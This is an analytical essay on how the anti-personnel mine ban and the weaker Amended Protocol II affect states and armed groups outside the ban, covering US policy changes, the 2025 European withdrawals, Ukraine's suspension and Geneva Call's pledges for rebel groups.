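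Myanmar and Syria make the group without a fallback look worse on mine use, but both were fighting civil wars, and neither survey lists any use by Iran or North Korea. Myanmar's case also shows that a government can talk as if it follows the protocol while being far from it. In June 2018 a defence official told Landmine Monitor that the army laid mines strictly in self-defence and in well-mapped areas. That September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the army had laid mines with the intended or foreseeable effect of injuring Rohingya civilians as they fled to Bangladesh.

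### The India–Pakistan border in 2001 and 2002

In December 2001, after gunmen attacked India's parliament, India and Pakistan massed troops along their border and laid large numbers of anti-personnel mines. Blom calls this one of the largest mine-laying operations anywhere since 1997. Both states had joined the protocol but refused the ban, so the crisis tested whether they would follow the weaker rules under military pressure.

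Both governments could lay the mines without breaking the protocol. A defended border is a military objective, and the protocol doesn't limit how many mines an army may lay there. Mines made after 1 January 1997 had to be detectable. Older mines did too, unless the government had claimed the nine-year postponement, in which case its army could still legally lay plastic ones. Long-lived mines had to be inside fenced, marked areas under military watch, and both armies had to record the minefields' locations. Once the confrontation ended, they had to clear the mines or keep guarding them. The exemption for an army that loses its ground to the enemy would have been hard to invoke, because no general war followed and the troops pulled back late in 2002.

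If both armies did all this, the protocol prevented a good deal of harm. Much of the border in Punjab runs through farmland, and a fenced and mapped minefield is far less dangerous to the people who farm there. But it is hard to tell whether the armies complied. The protocol gave nobody the right to inspect the minefields, and the parties' annual reports are poor evidence because each government had an interest in looking careful.

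It is much clearer that neither the protocol, which both states had joined, nor the ban, which had been in force for nearly three years, limited the number of mines they laid. Spillover from the ban failed when the governments most wanted the weapon. Both had moratoria on exports at the time, so they partly complied by not selling mines, which was easy for them to give up, but not by refraining from laying them.

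The episode did not lead to regular mine use by either government. Landmine Monitor's 2018 survey reports new use by armed groups in both countries but none by government forces. This could mean that the norm holds except in emergencies, or just as easily that there has been no other emergency on the same scale.

### Bower's evidence that the ban influenced outsiders

Adam Bower has made the most sustained attempt to trace the ban's influence on states that rejected it. Using mainly Landmine Monitor's yearly reports, Bower counted 17 governments that used anti-personnel mines between 1997 and 1999, all but one of which were outside the treaty at the time. By 2009 and 2010, Myanmar was the only confirmed state user. Between these periods, Blom reports 13 governments using mines in the year to May 2001 and 9 in the year after.

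A falling count doesn't explain why governments stopped using mines, so Bower also looked at how they responded to accusations of using them. Georgia, which has never joined the ban, repeatedly denied that it had mined the area around the breakaway region of South Ossetia and said it was keeping to its own moratorium. Eritrea and Ethiopia accused each other of laying mines during their border war of 1998 to 2000, as did Georgia and Russia in 2008. A government outside the treaty would not break it by using mines, so Bower infers that such governments deny using them because mine use has become discreditable, even for states that never promised to give mines up.

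Other governments admitted using mines and made excuses. Sri Lanka told the ban's members in 2004 that its forces had been compelled to lay mines in self-defence during the civil war, and had properly marked and recorded them. Bower argues that such excuses support the norm, because a government that pleads special circumstances accepts that mines are normally off limits. Less encouragingly, Sri Lanka was defending itself to the ban's members by the weaker rule, since marking and record-keeping are the protocol's standards. It joined the ban in December 2017, eight years after the war ended.

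Russia said openly that it used mines to protect important sites in Chechnya and elsewhere, and treated this as ordinary military practice. Bower considers such open use more troubling for the norm than secret violations. China, India, Israel, Pakistan and the United States also insisted on a right to use mines, but in milder language. China praised the ban's humanitarian aims in 2003, and India has repeatedly said it is committed to eliminating the weapons eventually.

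UN votes show the same mixture. The General Assembly passes a resolution supporting the ban each year, and in December 2017 the vote was 168 in favour, none against and 16 abstentions. Of the seven holdouts that joined the protocol, all except China are among the 14 states that Landmine Monitor lists as consistent abstainers. A government gives up nothing by abstaining, so these votes are weak evidence of what these governments would do in a war.

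In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2015), Bower concludes from the mine case that the ban created a new social standard and changed behaviour even among major military powers. The argument is weak in its use of governments' denials that they lay mines. If governments hide their mine-laying because it is shameful, the shame is real, but there are also more users than the confirmed count shows. Stronger evidence from denials therefore makes the fall in that count less reliable. The denials and the falling count can still both be partly right, since a government that has to hide its mines will probably lay fewer of them.

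Bower's findings for the International Criminal Court are weaker. The Rome Statute, a 1998 treaty, created the Court to try individuals for crimes such as genocide, and the United States, China and Russia have stayed out. Birdsall (2018), reviewing Bower's 2017 book *Norms Without the Great Powers*, reports that the pressure on outsiders to accept the Court's norms has worked only in part. Non-members have affected the Court's standing, and have found that they have less freedom of action than they expected.

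Bower's explanation is that the Court intrudes further on national sovereignty and depends more on what powerful states contribute. The mine ban can work without American help as long as American forces leave their mines in storage. A court needs resources and cooperation from governments, which gives powerful states more ways to obstruct it. Spillover should therefore be strongest when a holdout can follow the rule just by not doing something.

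### Whether the protocol undermined the ban

Bower sees the protocol as a rival authority to the ban rather than a harmless second best. Birdsall summarises the book's warning that some non-members try to escape the ban through alternative legal structures, which narrow the conditions for using mines without ending their use. The protocol is the obvious example. Supporters of the ban hold that mines are indiscriminate by nature because either a soldier or a child can set one off, while supporters of the protocol blame careless use and bad design. A government that joins the protocol can say it has dealt with the humanitarian problem, which weakens the case for giving up mines.

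The dispute over anti-vehicle mines is the best evidence for this argument. Some of these mines have tripwires or other sensitive fuses that a person can set off. Austria, Canada, Norway and South Africa held that the ban covers anti-vehicle mines that explode when someone disturbs them by accident. Denmark, France, Japan and the United Kingdom disagreed, and preferred to discuss anti-vehicle mines in the CCW. They had some support in the text, since under the ban a mine meant for vehicles does not become an anti-personnel mine just because it has an anti-tampering device.

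Twelve states, including Denmark and the United States, proposed in the CCW that all anti-vehicle mines be detectable and that scattered ones destroy or neutralise themselves. In December 2002 China, India, Pakistan and Russia objected that these mines were essential to their defence and that developing countries could not afford to refit them. The CCW decides by consensus, so the proposal failed, and no such protocol has followed. Members of the ban had moved the question there from a treaty that can decide by majority vote, which gave states outside the ban a veto. This is a disadvantage of having two tiers that would not appear in any count of members or withdrawals.

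The case for the protocol starts with China, India, Pakistan and Russia, which would probably have refused the ban anyway. For them, the realistic alternative to the protocol was the old 1980 rules. No member left the ban before 2025, so until then the protocol could have drawn states away from the ban only by keeping them from joining. The only governments that openly prefer the protocol have hostile neighbours and large minefields to defend.

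In the previous section's inequality, *D*, the number of members that downgrade, was close to zero for more than two decades, so the fallback needed only a small advantage over spillover to be worth having. The size of that advantage depended on whether a holdout was fighting. In peacetime the ban's stigma kept most holdouts from laying mines, so the protocol's rules on fencing and detectability had little to regulate. When a holdout did lay mines, spillover had already failed, and only the protocol placed any requirements on the holdout. The protocol is therefore best understood as insurance. Its value depends on armies following its rules in a crisis, which nobody could check in 2002.

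### Other reasons for the decline

Some of the decline in mine use may have come from wars ending. Of the governments that Blom lists as using mines in 2001 and 2002, Angola's had made peace with its rebels by the end of 2002, Nepal's did so in 2006 and Sri Lanka's won its war in 2009. None of them needed a norm to stop laying mines after that. Myanmar's civil wars continued and so did its mine-laying. Bower answers that armed conflict remained common worldwide while mine use fell sharply. That is a fair reply to the claim that peace explains the whole decline, but it doesn't show how much of the decline came from these particular governments' wars ending.

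Bower also points to Finland, Lebanon and Poland, which had historically aggressive neighbours and did not mine their borders. Only Lebanon was in a conflict along those borders at the time, with Israel in 2006. Finland and Poland later joined the ban and have since left it.

The supply of mines probably matters more than the debate over norms suggests. By 2002, 41 states had stopped making anti-personnel mines, and 8 of the 12 largest producers had joined the ban. A poor government that wanted mines had far fewer sellers to approach, whether or not it felt any shame about using them. This effect on outsiders still counts as spillover, but it works differently from the one Bower describes and would not stop a holdout that makes its own mines. India, Pakistan, Russia and Myanmar all used mines in 2001 and 2002, and all four were producers.

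The count records how many governments used mines, not how many mines they laid, so India and Pakistan add two to the total for 2001 and 2002, the same as two governments that each laid a few dozen mines. It includes only use that researchers could confirm, and in Syria they often could not reach the places where fighting took place. It also leaves out armed groups, which laid improvised mines in at least eight countries in the year to October 2018. Those mines were causing a rise in casualties at a time when only one government was confirmed to have used mines.

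## The mine rules under pressure: American reversals and European withdrawals

In 2018 Landmine Monitor confirmed new mine-laying by only one government, Myanmar's. Its 2026 report lists five: Myanmar, Russia, Ukraine, North Korea and Iran, according to the Associated Press story *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (ABC News, 2026). Russia and Ukraine both belong to Amended Protocol II, and Ukraine also belongs to the Mine Ban Treaty. Over the same years the United States changed its landmine policy three times and five European states left the treaty.

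### The American record from 1992 to 2024

American restraint began in 1992, when Congress stopped exports of anti-personnel mines for one year, a moratorium it later renewed several times. The halts in use and production began without any rule. American forces used mines in the Gulf War of 1991 and then stopped, apart from the single incident in Afghanistan. The country has made no new mines since 1997, as Amnesty International USA noted when criticising a later policy. The Pentagon had about three million mines in storage and little need for more.

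President Clinton's administration had aimed to join the ban by 2006 if it could find substitutes for the mines. President George W. Bush dropped that aim in February 2004 and adopted a policy that, like the protocol, distinguished mines by how long they last. After 2010 American forces would give up persistent mines, which stay live until somebody steps on them or clears them, but they could keep using self-destructing mines anywhere. Later administrations have mostly argued over whether to keep that distinction or move towards a complete ban.

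The Obama administration moved towards the ban. On 27 June 2014, the last day of a treaty review conference in Mozambique, it stopped the production and acquisition of anti-personnel mines. It also promised to "diligently" pursue solutions that would "ultimately" let the United States join the treaty, according to the law and policy site Just Security. Later that year it limited use of the mines to the Korean peninsula.

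The Trump administration reversed this in January 2020. According to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's mine policy profile, *United States* (2020), the new rules let American forces develop, produce and use mines anywhere, provided the mines destroyed and deactivated themselves. The decision to lay them passed to combatant commanders, the generals and admirals who run American operations in each region.

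President Biden's Pentagon did not change the mine policy at once. In 2021 one of its officials wrote that mines were a tool the military "cannot responsibly forgo", according to the defence publisher Janes. Later that day the press secretary, John Kirby, called that statement accurate but said the policy was under review. In June 2022 Biden restored the Korean limit and said the United States aimed to join the treaty eventually.

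Less than two and a half years later, the same administration made an exception to that policy. In November 2024 it agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, and twelve days later it approved a second batch, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. Matthew Miller, a State Department spokesman, defended the mines as non-persistent and said they would become inert within two weeks, The Moscow Times (2024) reported. He acknowledged that Ukraine would still have to clear unexploded ordnance after the war.

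The protocol permits such a transfer, while the ban forbids Ukraine to accept it. The United States broke neither treaty, but it helped a member of the ban to break one, and its public defence relied on the protocol's distinction between persistent and non-persistent mines. This is the clearest example in the American record of how a fallback can damage a ban without any member withdrawing.

### The memo of December 2025

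Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memo of 2 December 2025 restored roughly the 2020 position. The Department of War (2025), as the administration now calls the Pentagon, attached an interim policy with no geographic limit. Combatant commanders may authorise mines when necessary for success in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances", and they notify the secretary afterwards. The armed forces may destroy stored mines only if they are unsafe or no longer work, so the stockpile will shrink only through decay.

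Hegseth argues that mines slow an attacker and push enemy troops into places where American fire can reach them, while requiring fewer soldiers and munitions. The ban's supporters would mostly accept this description but object to the harm the same mines do to civilians.

The interim policy cites the protocol and follows its rules for scattered mines. It is stricter on hand-laid mines, which must self-destruct within 30 days even inside a fenced and guarded area. Every administration since Bush's has maintained his promise not to use persistent mines.

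Hegseth wanted a final policy recommended within 90 days, by 2 March 2026. On 3 April, Human Rights Watch was still asking what the current policy was in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published a final policy since, which would leave the interim rules in force.

| American restraint | Basis | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
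| No exports | Law from 1992, later policy as well | Exception for Ukraine, 2024 |
| No production | Habit from 1997, policy from 2014 | Permission returned in 2020, ended in 2022, returned in 2025 |
| No use outside Korea | Policy from 2014 | Lifted in 2020, restored in 2022, lifted in 2025 |
| Almost no use anywhere | Habit from 1991 | One known use, in 2002 |
| No persistent mines | Policy from 2004 | Kept by every administration |
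| Scattered mines must self-destruct | Treaty law, through the protocol | Still in force |

The restraints that came closest to the ban were the easiest to undo. A president or defence secretary could drop them with a signature, and successive administrations did so in 2020 and 2025. The protocol's rules lasted, but they required little change. American scatterable mines already self-destructed before 1996, so the protocol turned an existing practice into a legal duty. Downs and colleagues would call that a shallow commitment, and its survival is little evidence that the protocol can change a holdout's behaviour.

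American practice was more restrained than American policy. From 2004 to 2014, and again from early 2020 to mid-2022, American forces had permission to lay self-destructing mines anywhere, and by Abramson's account they laid none, even in Afghanistan and Iraq. Stigma may explain part of this. A more practical reason is that many of the allies fighting beside them had joined the ban, which forbids members to help anyone use the mines, so laying them would have complicated joint operations. If that reason mattered, the ban influenced the United States through its allies' obligations. That influence is now weaker on Russia's borders, where five of those allies have left the ban.

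### American mines in Iran

In March 2026, a month into an American and Israeli war against Iran, photographs showed mines scattered in a village near the Iranian city of Shiraz. Four munitions experts identified them as American anti-tank mines from the air-dropped Gator system, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran images appear to show land mines scattered by U.S. forces* (2026). The village is about three miles from a ballistic missile site, and the purpose of the mines may have been to stop mobile launchers from reaching it. Iranian state media reported at least one death. US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, declined to comment.

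Anti-tank mines fall outside the Mine Ban Treaty, so the photographs alone do not show a break with three decades of practice. However, a standard Gator bomb reportedly holds 22 anti-personnel mines as well as 72 anti-tank mines. The Aviationist's *U.S. F-16 Shown with Mine-Dispensing Cluster Bombs* (2026) identified Gator bombs on American jets in Central Command photographs, and added that the military might have removed the anti-personnel mines to reduce harm to civilians. No anti-personnel mines are visible in the images from Shiraz.

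If the Air Force did remove the anti-personnel mines, that would be unusually good evidence that the ban influenced a holdout, because the new policy allowed their use and removing them made the weapon less effective. If it left them in, American forces laid anti-personnel mines on a large scale for the first time since 1991. The protocol provides for no inspections that could establish which happened.

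It does require effective advance warning of any mines that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit, and the interim policy repeats that duty. Human Rights Watch asked Hegseth whether American forces had warned the population before or after the drop. Iranian state media told people not to touch the cans, but only after the mines were on the ground.

### The five European departures

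The withdrawals began in March 2025, when ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended that their countries leave the ban. Finland's prime minister took the same position in April. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June and left on 27 December. Finland gave notice on 10 July and left on 10 January 2026. Poland gave notice on 20 August and left on 20 February 2026.

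All five governments cited Russia as a reason for withdrawing. The Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* (2025) attributes the decision to defence needs in a worsening security environment, and adds that Finland still supports the treaty's humanitarian goals. The remaining members expressed "regret" in the final report of their December 2025 meeting. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, objected that this wording was too weak.

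Membership fell by less than five, because Lebanon joined during the same period, despite repeated wars with Israel.

Finland is the best documented case of how withdrawal works in practice. It finished destroying its stockpile of more than one million mines in August 2015, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's website. It now wants about a million again, a plan that Overton (2026) criticises in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*, written for the British charity Action on Armed Violence. In February 2026 the army had no stock of the banned mines and was training with a directional charge instead, according to an Agence France-Presse report on Space War. Riku Mikkonen, the army's inspector of engineers, expected Finnish industry to supply the mines within two years.

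The design of these mines matters for the protocol. Finland's defence minister, Antti Häkkänen, spoke of technologically advanced mines, the first of which might be ready in 2027, according to Ukrinform's *Finland plans to produce anti-personnel mines*. The Defence Forces, however, want simple mines first and will consider sensors, remote control and automatic neutralisation later, according to StratPost's *Finland Plans Landmines After Ottawa-Ban Exit*.

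Finland and the other four states leaving the mine ban remain bound by Amended Protocol II, so Finland's simple hand-laid mines will still have to meet the protocol's rules on detectability and fencing. The American interim policy would rule out any of these mines that lacked a self-destruct mechanism. On this point, Finland plans to do less than the United States, which never joined the ban.

The protocol is also weakest in the situation Finland is preparing for, because its exemption for ground lost to the enemy would apply if an invading army pushed Finnish troops back.

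Poland and Lithuania plan to make mines too. By November 2026 Poland and Finland intended to produce millions, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026). Poland's exit cleared the way for mines along its eastern border, according to a news summary in Counter-IED Report, *Finland and Lithuania set to produce anti-personnel mines*. People trying to reach the European Union on foot have crossed parts of that border since 2021, so fencing and marking minefields would protect civilians there even if Russia never attacked. None of the five countries that withdrew appears on the 2026 list of governments that used mines.

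### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine, which could not leave the treaty while at war, announced on 18 July 2025 that it was suspending it.

The law gave the suspension little support. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may suspend a treaty only on grounds found in that treaty or in the convention, and the Mine Ban Treaty has none. The convention allows suspension for a fundamental change of circumstances, but generally only if the parties did not foresee the change. The mine ban's negotiators plainly foresaw war, since they wrote a rule for members that try to leave during one.

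Ukraine stayed away when the members met in Geneva from 1 to 5 December 2025. After difficult negotiations, the members agreed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among the members that had also filed formal objections with the UN Secretary-General, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. Rune Dale-Andresen, a director at Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines in Ukraine, argued that accepting Ukraine's suspension would have let other countries set aside their duties in wartime.

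Ukraine's government had a serious counterargument, though a political one. Russia had refused the ban and was laying mines on Ukrainian land, while Ukraine was defending itself under the ban. The treaty has no exception for this situation, and adding one would have removed most of its force, because a government that wants to use mines usually has an enemy that might use them too.

The members' decision settled what the treaty requires, but practice was already diverging from it. In November 2024 Ukraine was still investigating allegations that its forces had used anti-personnel mines in 2022. A year later, Global Issues' *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (2025) reported that the Monitor's researchers had cited signs of new use, including mines apparently dropped by drones. By 2026 the researchers had concluded that Ukraine was using the mines. The American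 deliveries came between the alleged use in 2022 and that conclusion.

Ukraine has not made the same claim about the protocol that it makes about the ban. If a drone counts as an aircraft, which seems the natural reading, the protocol requires any anti-personnel mine it drops to destroy itself. On that reading, the 1996 wording covers mines delivered by drone, which were hardly imaginable at the time. The rule would protect some Ukrainian farmers if both armies followed it.

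### Russia's mines and the casualties of 2025

Russia's conduct in Ukraine is the most damaging evidence against the protocol. Its forces have used mines on a very large scale, and Ukraine is now among the most heavily mined countries in the world. Norwegian People's Aid expects clearance to take several decades. Russia took on the protocol's duties only in 2005, after the mine-laying in Chechnya described earlier, yet it has used mines on a larger scale in Ukraine.

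As on the India–Pakistan border, laying so many mines does not in itself breach the protocol. Leaving minefields unmarked could, but an army under constant fire can often claim that the enemy made marking impossible. The protocol may have improved some minefields that nobody has been able to examine, but it did nothing to keep down the number of mines, which will determine how long clearance takes.

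Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest figure since 2020. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports 4,930 injured and at least 1,955 dead. Presumably nobody recorded whether the other 44 survived. About 84 percent of the casualties were civilians, and half were children.

These figures are a poor measure of current mine-laying. Myanmar had 1,891 casualties, the most of any country for the third year running, and both its army and its opponents are using mines now. Syria had 1,602, up by more than half, mostly because the Assad government fell in late 2024 and people were returning to land that still held old mines and shells. The two countries together account for half the world total, and neither belongs to the ban or the protocol. Their casualties are weak evidence for either treaty, though, because both countries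 also had long civil wars, and joining the protocol would not have bound them to use fewer mines.

No one has yet reported that the five departures have added to this toll, and any increase could take years to appear. A mine that Finland makes in 2027 may sit in a depot for decades, and it would cause casualties only once someone laid it in a war.

### Would they have left without the protocol?

The protocol gave India a respectable reason for staying out of the ban, and it could give other governments a respectable reason for leaving. The American deliveries may also have made leaving easier to justify, because in November 2024 the United States, a friendly government that had promised to work towards the ban, publicly defended mines on the protocol's terms. Four months later, ministers from the Baltic states and Poland recommended withdrawal.

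The timing fits this account, but the governments' stated reasons do not support it. They cited Russia, and neither Abramson's history of the departures nor the Associated Press mentions the protocol among their reasons. Public explanations can leave out some reasons, and a government bill that cited the protocol to reassure legislators would be better evidence. But it might show only how ministers answered critics after deciding to withdraw.

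Geography is much stronger evidence that the war prompted the withdrawals. All five countries that left border Russia, counting its Kaliningrad region on the Baltic. No member left in the ban's first 26 years, although the weaker protocol was available throughout. Lithuania also left the treaty banning cluster munitions in March 2025, though no weaker treaty on those weapons existed, so it evidently did not need a fallback to leave a ban.

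The danger from Russia does not fully explain the withdrawals either. Norway borders Russia and belongs to the same military alliance as the five states that left, yet it stayed in the ban and formally objected to Ukraine's suspension. Its border with Russia is short and lies in the far north, which may make mines less useful there. Norway's attachment to a treaty that its government helped to create in Oslo probably also mattered. Since Norway had accepted the same fallback protocol as the five, the protocol cannot explain why they left and it stayed.

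How to count the departures depends on this judgement. In the ten-state example, each move from the ban to the weaker rule lost 6 units, so the protocol caused a loss of 30 if it drew all five states out. If the war would have driven them out anyway, the protocol caused none of that loss, and whatever it still makes them do is a gain. That gain could be as much as 4 units per state, or almost nothing if they would have fenced and mapped their minefields without the protocol.

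The evidence points to the war as the cause of the departures, so they are a weak argument against having a fallback. The protocol's remaining effect on the five is harder to judge. It may be small, because countries such as Finland and Poland would be laying mines on their own soil, where their soldiers have to move and their farmers have to return. They have good reason to keep maps and use detectable mines whether or not a treaty requires it. Russia had no such reason in Ukraine, where other people would live with the mines.

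## Armed groups that cannot join the mine treaty

Only states can join the Mine Ban Treaty or Amended Protocol II, but rebel armies lay mines too. *Monitoring armed non-state actor compliance with humanitarian norms* (Bongard and Somer, 2011) reports that monitors for the campaign against landmines identified mine use by armed groups in at least 28 countries and by 21 governments from 1999 to 2009. Bongard and Somer worked for Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation that offers armed groups a pledge of their own. The pledge is as strict as the treaty ban, so it isn't a weaker fallback. It tests whether actors outside a treaty will accept the treaty's rule if they have a separate way to commit to it.

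### Why a rebel army cannot sign

If a government let rebels ratify a treaty alongside it, it would come close to recognising them as a second government. The Mine Ban Treaty therefore deals with armed groups indirectly, by requiring members to punish anyone who breaks its rules on their territory. Landmine Monitor reports that more than 50 members have not passed adequate laws for this. A fighter who already faces a treason charge also has little to fear from an additional charge. Bongard and Somer add that groups may not feel bound by rules they did not help write and never formally accepted.

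Some of these groups function as governments but aren't recognized as such. The Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, proclaimed a republic that belongs to the African Union. The republic can't join the treaty because Western Sahara has no official representation at the UN. Polisario made the pledge instead, and by January 2019 it had destroyed the last of its stockpile of 20,493 mines, according to Geneva Call's *About us*.

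Members of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, the coalition that had pressed for the treaty, set up Geneva Call in 2000. Geneva Call launched the pledge, called the Deed of Commitment, the same year. In 2001 the Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army, a rebel movement in southern Sudan, became the first to sign.

### What a group promises

The text, published in full by Geneva Call (2023), commits a group not to use, produce, stockpile, retain or transfer anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". The group must destroy the mines it has, cooperate in clearing mines and helping victims, give its commanders the necessary orders and discipline fighters who disobey. It must allow inspections wherever mines may be present, and Geneva Call may publicise any breach.

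The pledge is stricter than the treaty in some respects. It covers anti-vehicle mines that a person can set off, an issue that divided the treaty's members, and it has no exception for mines kept for training. But unlike the treaty, it sets no deadline for destroying stockpiles. Geneva Call's *What are the Deeds of Commitment?* explains that groups must accept the text unaltered. States likewise must accept the treaty without reservations. Geneva Call now takes signatures only from groups whose orders reach every level of command and whose territory its staff can visit.

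The pledge is legally a unilateral declaration by the group, even though Geneva Call and the canton of Geneva also sign it and the canton keeps it in its archives. Signing does not change the group's legal status, which matters to governments that fear giving rebels legitimacy. The laws of war bind armed groups whether or not they sign, but do not impose a total ban on mines. The pledge adds that ban, but the only penalty for breaking it is publicity.

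### How Geneva Call checks

Signatories report on their own progress, and Geneva Call compares the reports with information from local campaigners, aid workers and journalists. By February 2012, 38 of the 41 signatories had reported, and the other three had dissolved soon after signing. Geneva Call's staff had also visited 29 signatories, none of which had ever refused a visit, although governments had sometimes blocked access.

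Geneva Call can also order an inspection on its own, because each group consents to inspections when it signs. The treaty's members need a majority vote to send investigators, and by 2012 they had never sent any.

Both systems applied to a case in Puntland, a self-governing region of Somalia whose authorities had made the pledge. In November 2006 UN monitors reported that Puntland had received 180 anti-personnel mines from Ethiopia, a member of the treaty. Puntland and Ethiopia both denied it. Geneva Call's team went to Puntland in July 2007, inspected several of the military camps named in the report and found only 48 banned mines, which the authorities had declared in 2004. A British demining group destroyed those in 2008 and another 460 later. The treaty's members never sent investigators to Ethiopia.

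An investigation in the Philippines was less conclusive. In 2002 the Moro Islamic Liberation Front admitted using explosives triggered by pulling a string, which it believed the pledge allowed. Geneva Call disagreed, because a passer-by could set some of them off, and the group agreed to stop. After new allegations in 2008, a second mission took more than a year to arrive, mainly because of the fighting. The team established that somebody had used anti-personnel mines in two incidents and probably in a third. Forces associated with the Front were likely involved in one of them, but the team couldn't prove it.

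Bongard and Somer judge compliance good overall and count one case with conclusive evidence of a breach. They were assessing their own employer, and they acknowledge that fighting, travel bans and lack of money often kept its staff away. If nobody can reach a group's territory, its record will stay clean even if it breaks its commitments.

### The game between a government and its rebels

*International Conventions and Non-State Actors*, by Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues, takes a more independent approach. It begins with a model in which a government decides whether to join the treaty, and then an armed group decides whether to make the pledge. If only the group signs, the government gets another chance to join. Each side that has signed then decides whether to stop using mines, without knowing the other's choice.

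A side that stops using mines loses a military advantage *w*, and its enemy gains the same amount. A side that signs but keeps using them loses *c* when it is caught. A "nice" type complies because its *c* is twice *w*, while a "mean" type cheats because its *c* is half of *w*. Neither side knows which type it faces. The government also gains reputation *r* if it joins first, gains none if it follows the group, and loses 2*r* if the group signs and it stays out.

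Suppose a nice government loses 10 by giving up mines, and *r* is 7. Joining first would gain it 7 and lose it 10, so it waits. If the group then signs, the government would lose 14 by staying out, so it joins. If *r* were 3, it would lose only 6 by staying out and would never join. The group's signature can change the government's decision only when *r* is between half and all of what the government loses militarily by giving up mines. A mean government joins at the start when *r* is 7, because it loses only 5 if it is caught.

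An armed group may sign a separate commitment to encourage its government to join the mine treaty, since the group benefits if its enemy gives up mines. Once the government has joined, the group no longer has this reason to sign.

The claim that a group's signature increases its government's loss from staying out of the treaty is an assumption of the model. If that loss were *r* instead of 2*r*, any government that would join later would also join at the start, and the group's signature would change nothing. Evidence for the claim has to come from the order in which the two sides signed.

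### Who signed first

| Order of signing, to 2009 | Countries | Groups that signed |
|---|---|---|
| Government first | Burundi, Philippines, Turkey | 5 |
| Group first, government later | Iraq, Sudan | 3 |
| Group first, government still outside | Myanmar, India, Iran, Morocco, Somalia | 33 |

Of the 41 groups, 36 signed before their governments did, so those 36 were not simply following their governments' example. But 17 of the 41 were in Somalia, which had hardly any central government whose example they could follow.

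Governments joined the treaty in 3 cases (8.8 percent) where an armed group had already signed, and in 5 cases (3.4 percent) where none had. This fits the model, but most of the difference would vanish if one fewer government had followed a group. Somalia has since joined, while Myanmar, India, Iran and Morocco remain outside. A group can also keep its pledge after it comes to power. South Sudan joined the treaty five months after independence, and Geneva Call pointed out that the country's leaders had renounced mines ten years earlier, as rebels.

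Gleditsch and colleagues also estimate that governments that had used mines were less likely to join the treaty while no group had signed (coefficient −1.364, standard error 0.741). After a group had signed, the coefficient was zero. Peace Science Digest's *Influencing Armed Nonstate Actors to Comply with Humanitarian Norms* takes this to imply that a group's signature might ease a government's worry about giving up mines. But that estimate comes from eight observations and has a standard error of 2.5, so it is compatible with almost any effect.

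### Whether signing changed mine use

The data have one entry per year for each government and armed group in about 20 countries where Geneva Call was working, from 2000 at the earliest to 2009. Gleditsch and colleagues first compared signatories with non-signatories, adjusting for factors such as earlier mine use, troop numbers and control of territory. They then modelled the two decisions to sign jointly with the decision to use mines, to allow for unmeasured causes that could affect all three. Negative numbers mean less mine use, and standard errors are in brackets.

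| Effect measured | Simple comparison | Allowing for who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty on the government's mine use | −0.647 (0.230) | −0.547 (0.440) |
| Pledge on the group's mine use | 0.042 (0.305) | −1.015 (0.466) |
| Treaty on the group's mine use | 0.507 (0.138) | 0.804 (0.343) |
| Pledge on the government's mine use | 0.283 (0.327) | −0.185 (0.436) |

In a simple comparison, the mine treaty appears to restrain governments, while the pledge shows no effect on armed groups. After accounting for who signs, the treaty's effect on governments is no longer statistically significant, which Gleditsch and colleagues attribute to selection bias. The same adjustment shows that the pledge has a statistically significant restraining effect on armed groups.

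The pledge's effect was hidden because the groups that signed were more inclined than others to use mines, for reasons not recorded in the data. If such groups then use mines about as often as non-signatories, something has restrained them. Geneva Call mostly approaches groups that have used mines, and Geneva Call (2007) reported that many of its 34 signatories at the time had been involved in using them. The first signatory is a counterexample, since the Sudanese movement had already stopped using mines when it signed.

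Under the corrected estimate of −1.015, a group that would otherwise have an even chance of using mines in a given year has about a 16 percent chance. The 95 percent range runs from about 3 to 46 percent, so the true effect could be very large or barely noticeable.

The finding that the treaty has no effect on governments is weaker than it sounds. Correcting for selection barely moved the estimate, from −0.647 to −0.547, but nearly doubled its standard error. By the same arithmetic, a government with an even chance of using mines would have a 26 percent chance after joining on the simple estimate and a 29 percent chance on the corrected one. The corrected estimate is too imprecise to rule out either a substantial benefit or no benefit. Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues (2011), a working paper with the same title, even found, after correcting for selection, that governments in the treaty were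 more likely to keep using mines. A result that changed that much between drafts should not carry much weight in an argument against the treaty.

Groups also used more mines when their government had joined the treaty, in both columns. A government without mines may leave its enemy freer to use them, or governments may have joined in countries where rebels were already laying more. Either way, the result does not suggest that the treaty's influence spread to the rebels.

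Only 13 pairings of a government and a group include a group that signed the pledge, partly because many signatories were too small to appear in the conflict data. The measure of mine use also counts bombs that fighters set off by remote control, which the pledge allows, so a group that switched to them would still count as a mine user even if it kept its pledge. Leaving out Somalia, or groups that Geneva Call never contacted, changed the results little except where the samples became very small.

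Gleditsch and colleagues suggest that armed groups may respond more than governments because signing offers them a rare chance of formal recognition, or because they are more vulnerable to monitoring. The study can't separate these explanations. Geneva Call had sought a signature from Colombia's largest rebel army, the FARC, since 2006 without success. The group gave up mines through a peace process instead, and began removing them in 2015.

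### Signatories and violations since then

Geneva Call's *Adoption of the Mine Ban Convention* (2017) reports that 49 groups had made the mine pledge by September 2017 and had "mainly respected" it. Gleditsch and colleagues give a slightly different count of 50 for the end of 2014. Neither figure is limited to active signatories. Of the 41 groups that had signed by February 2012, 19 had already dissolved, given up fighting or become part of a state.

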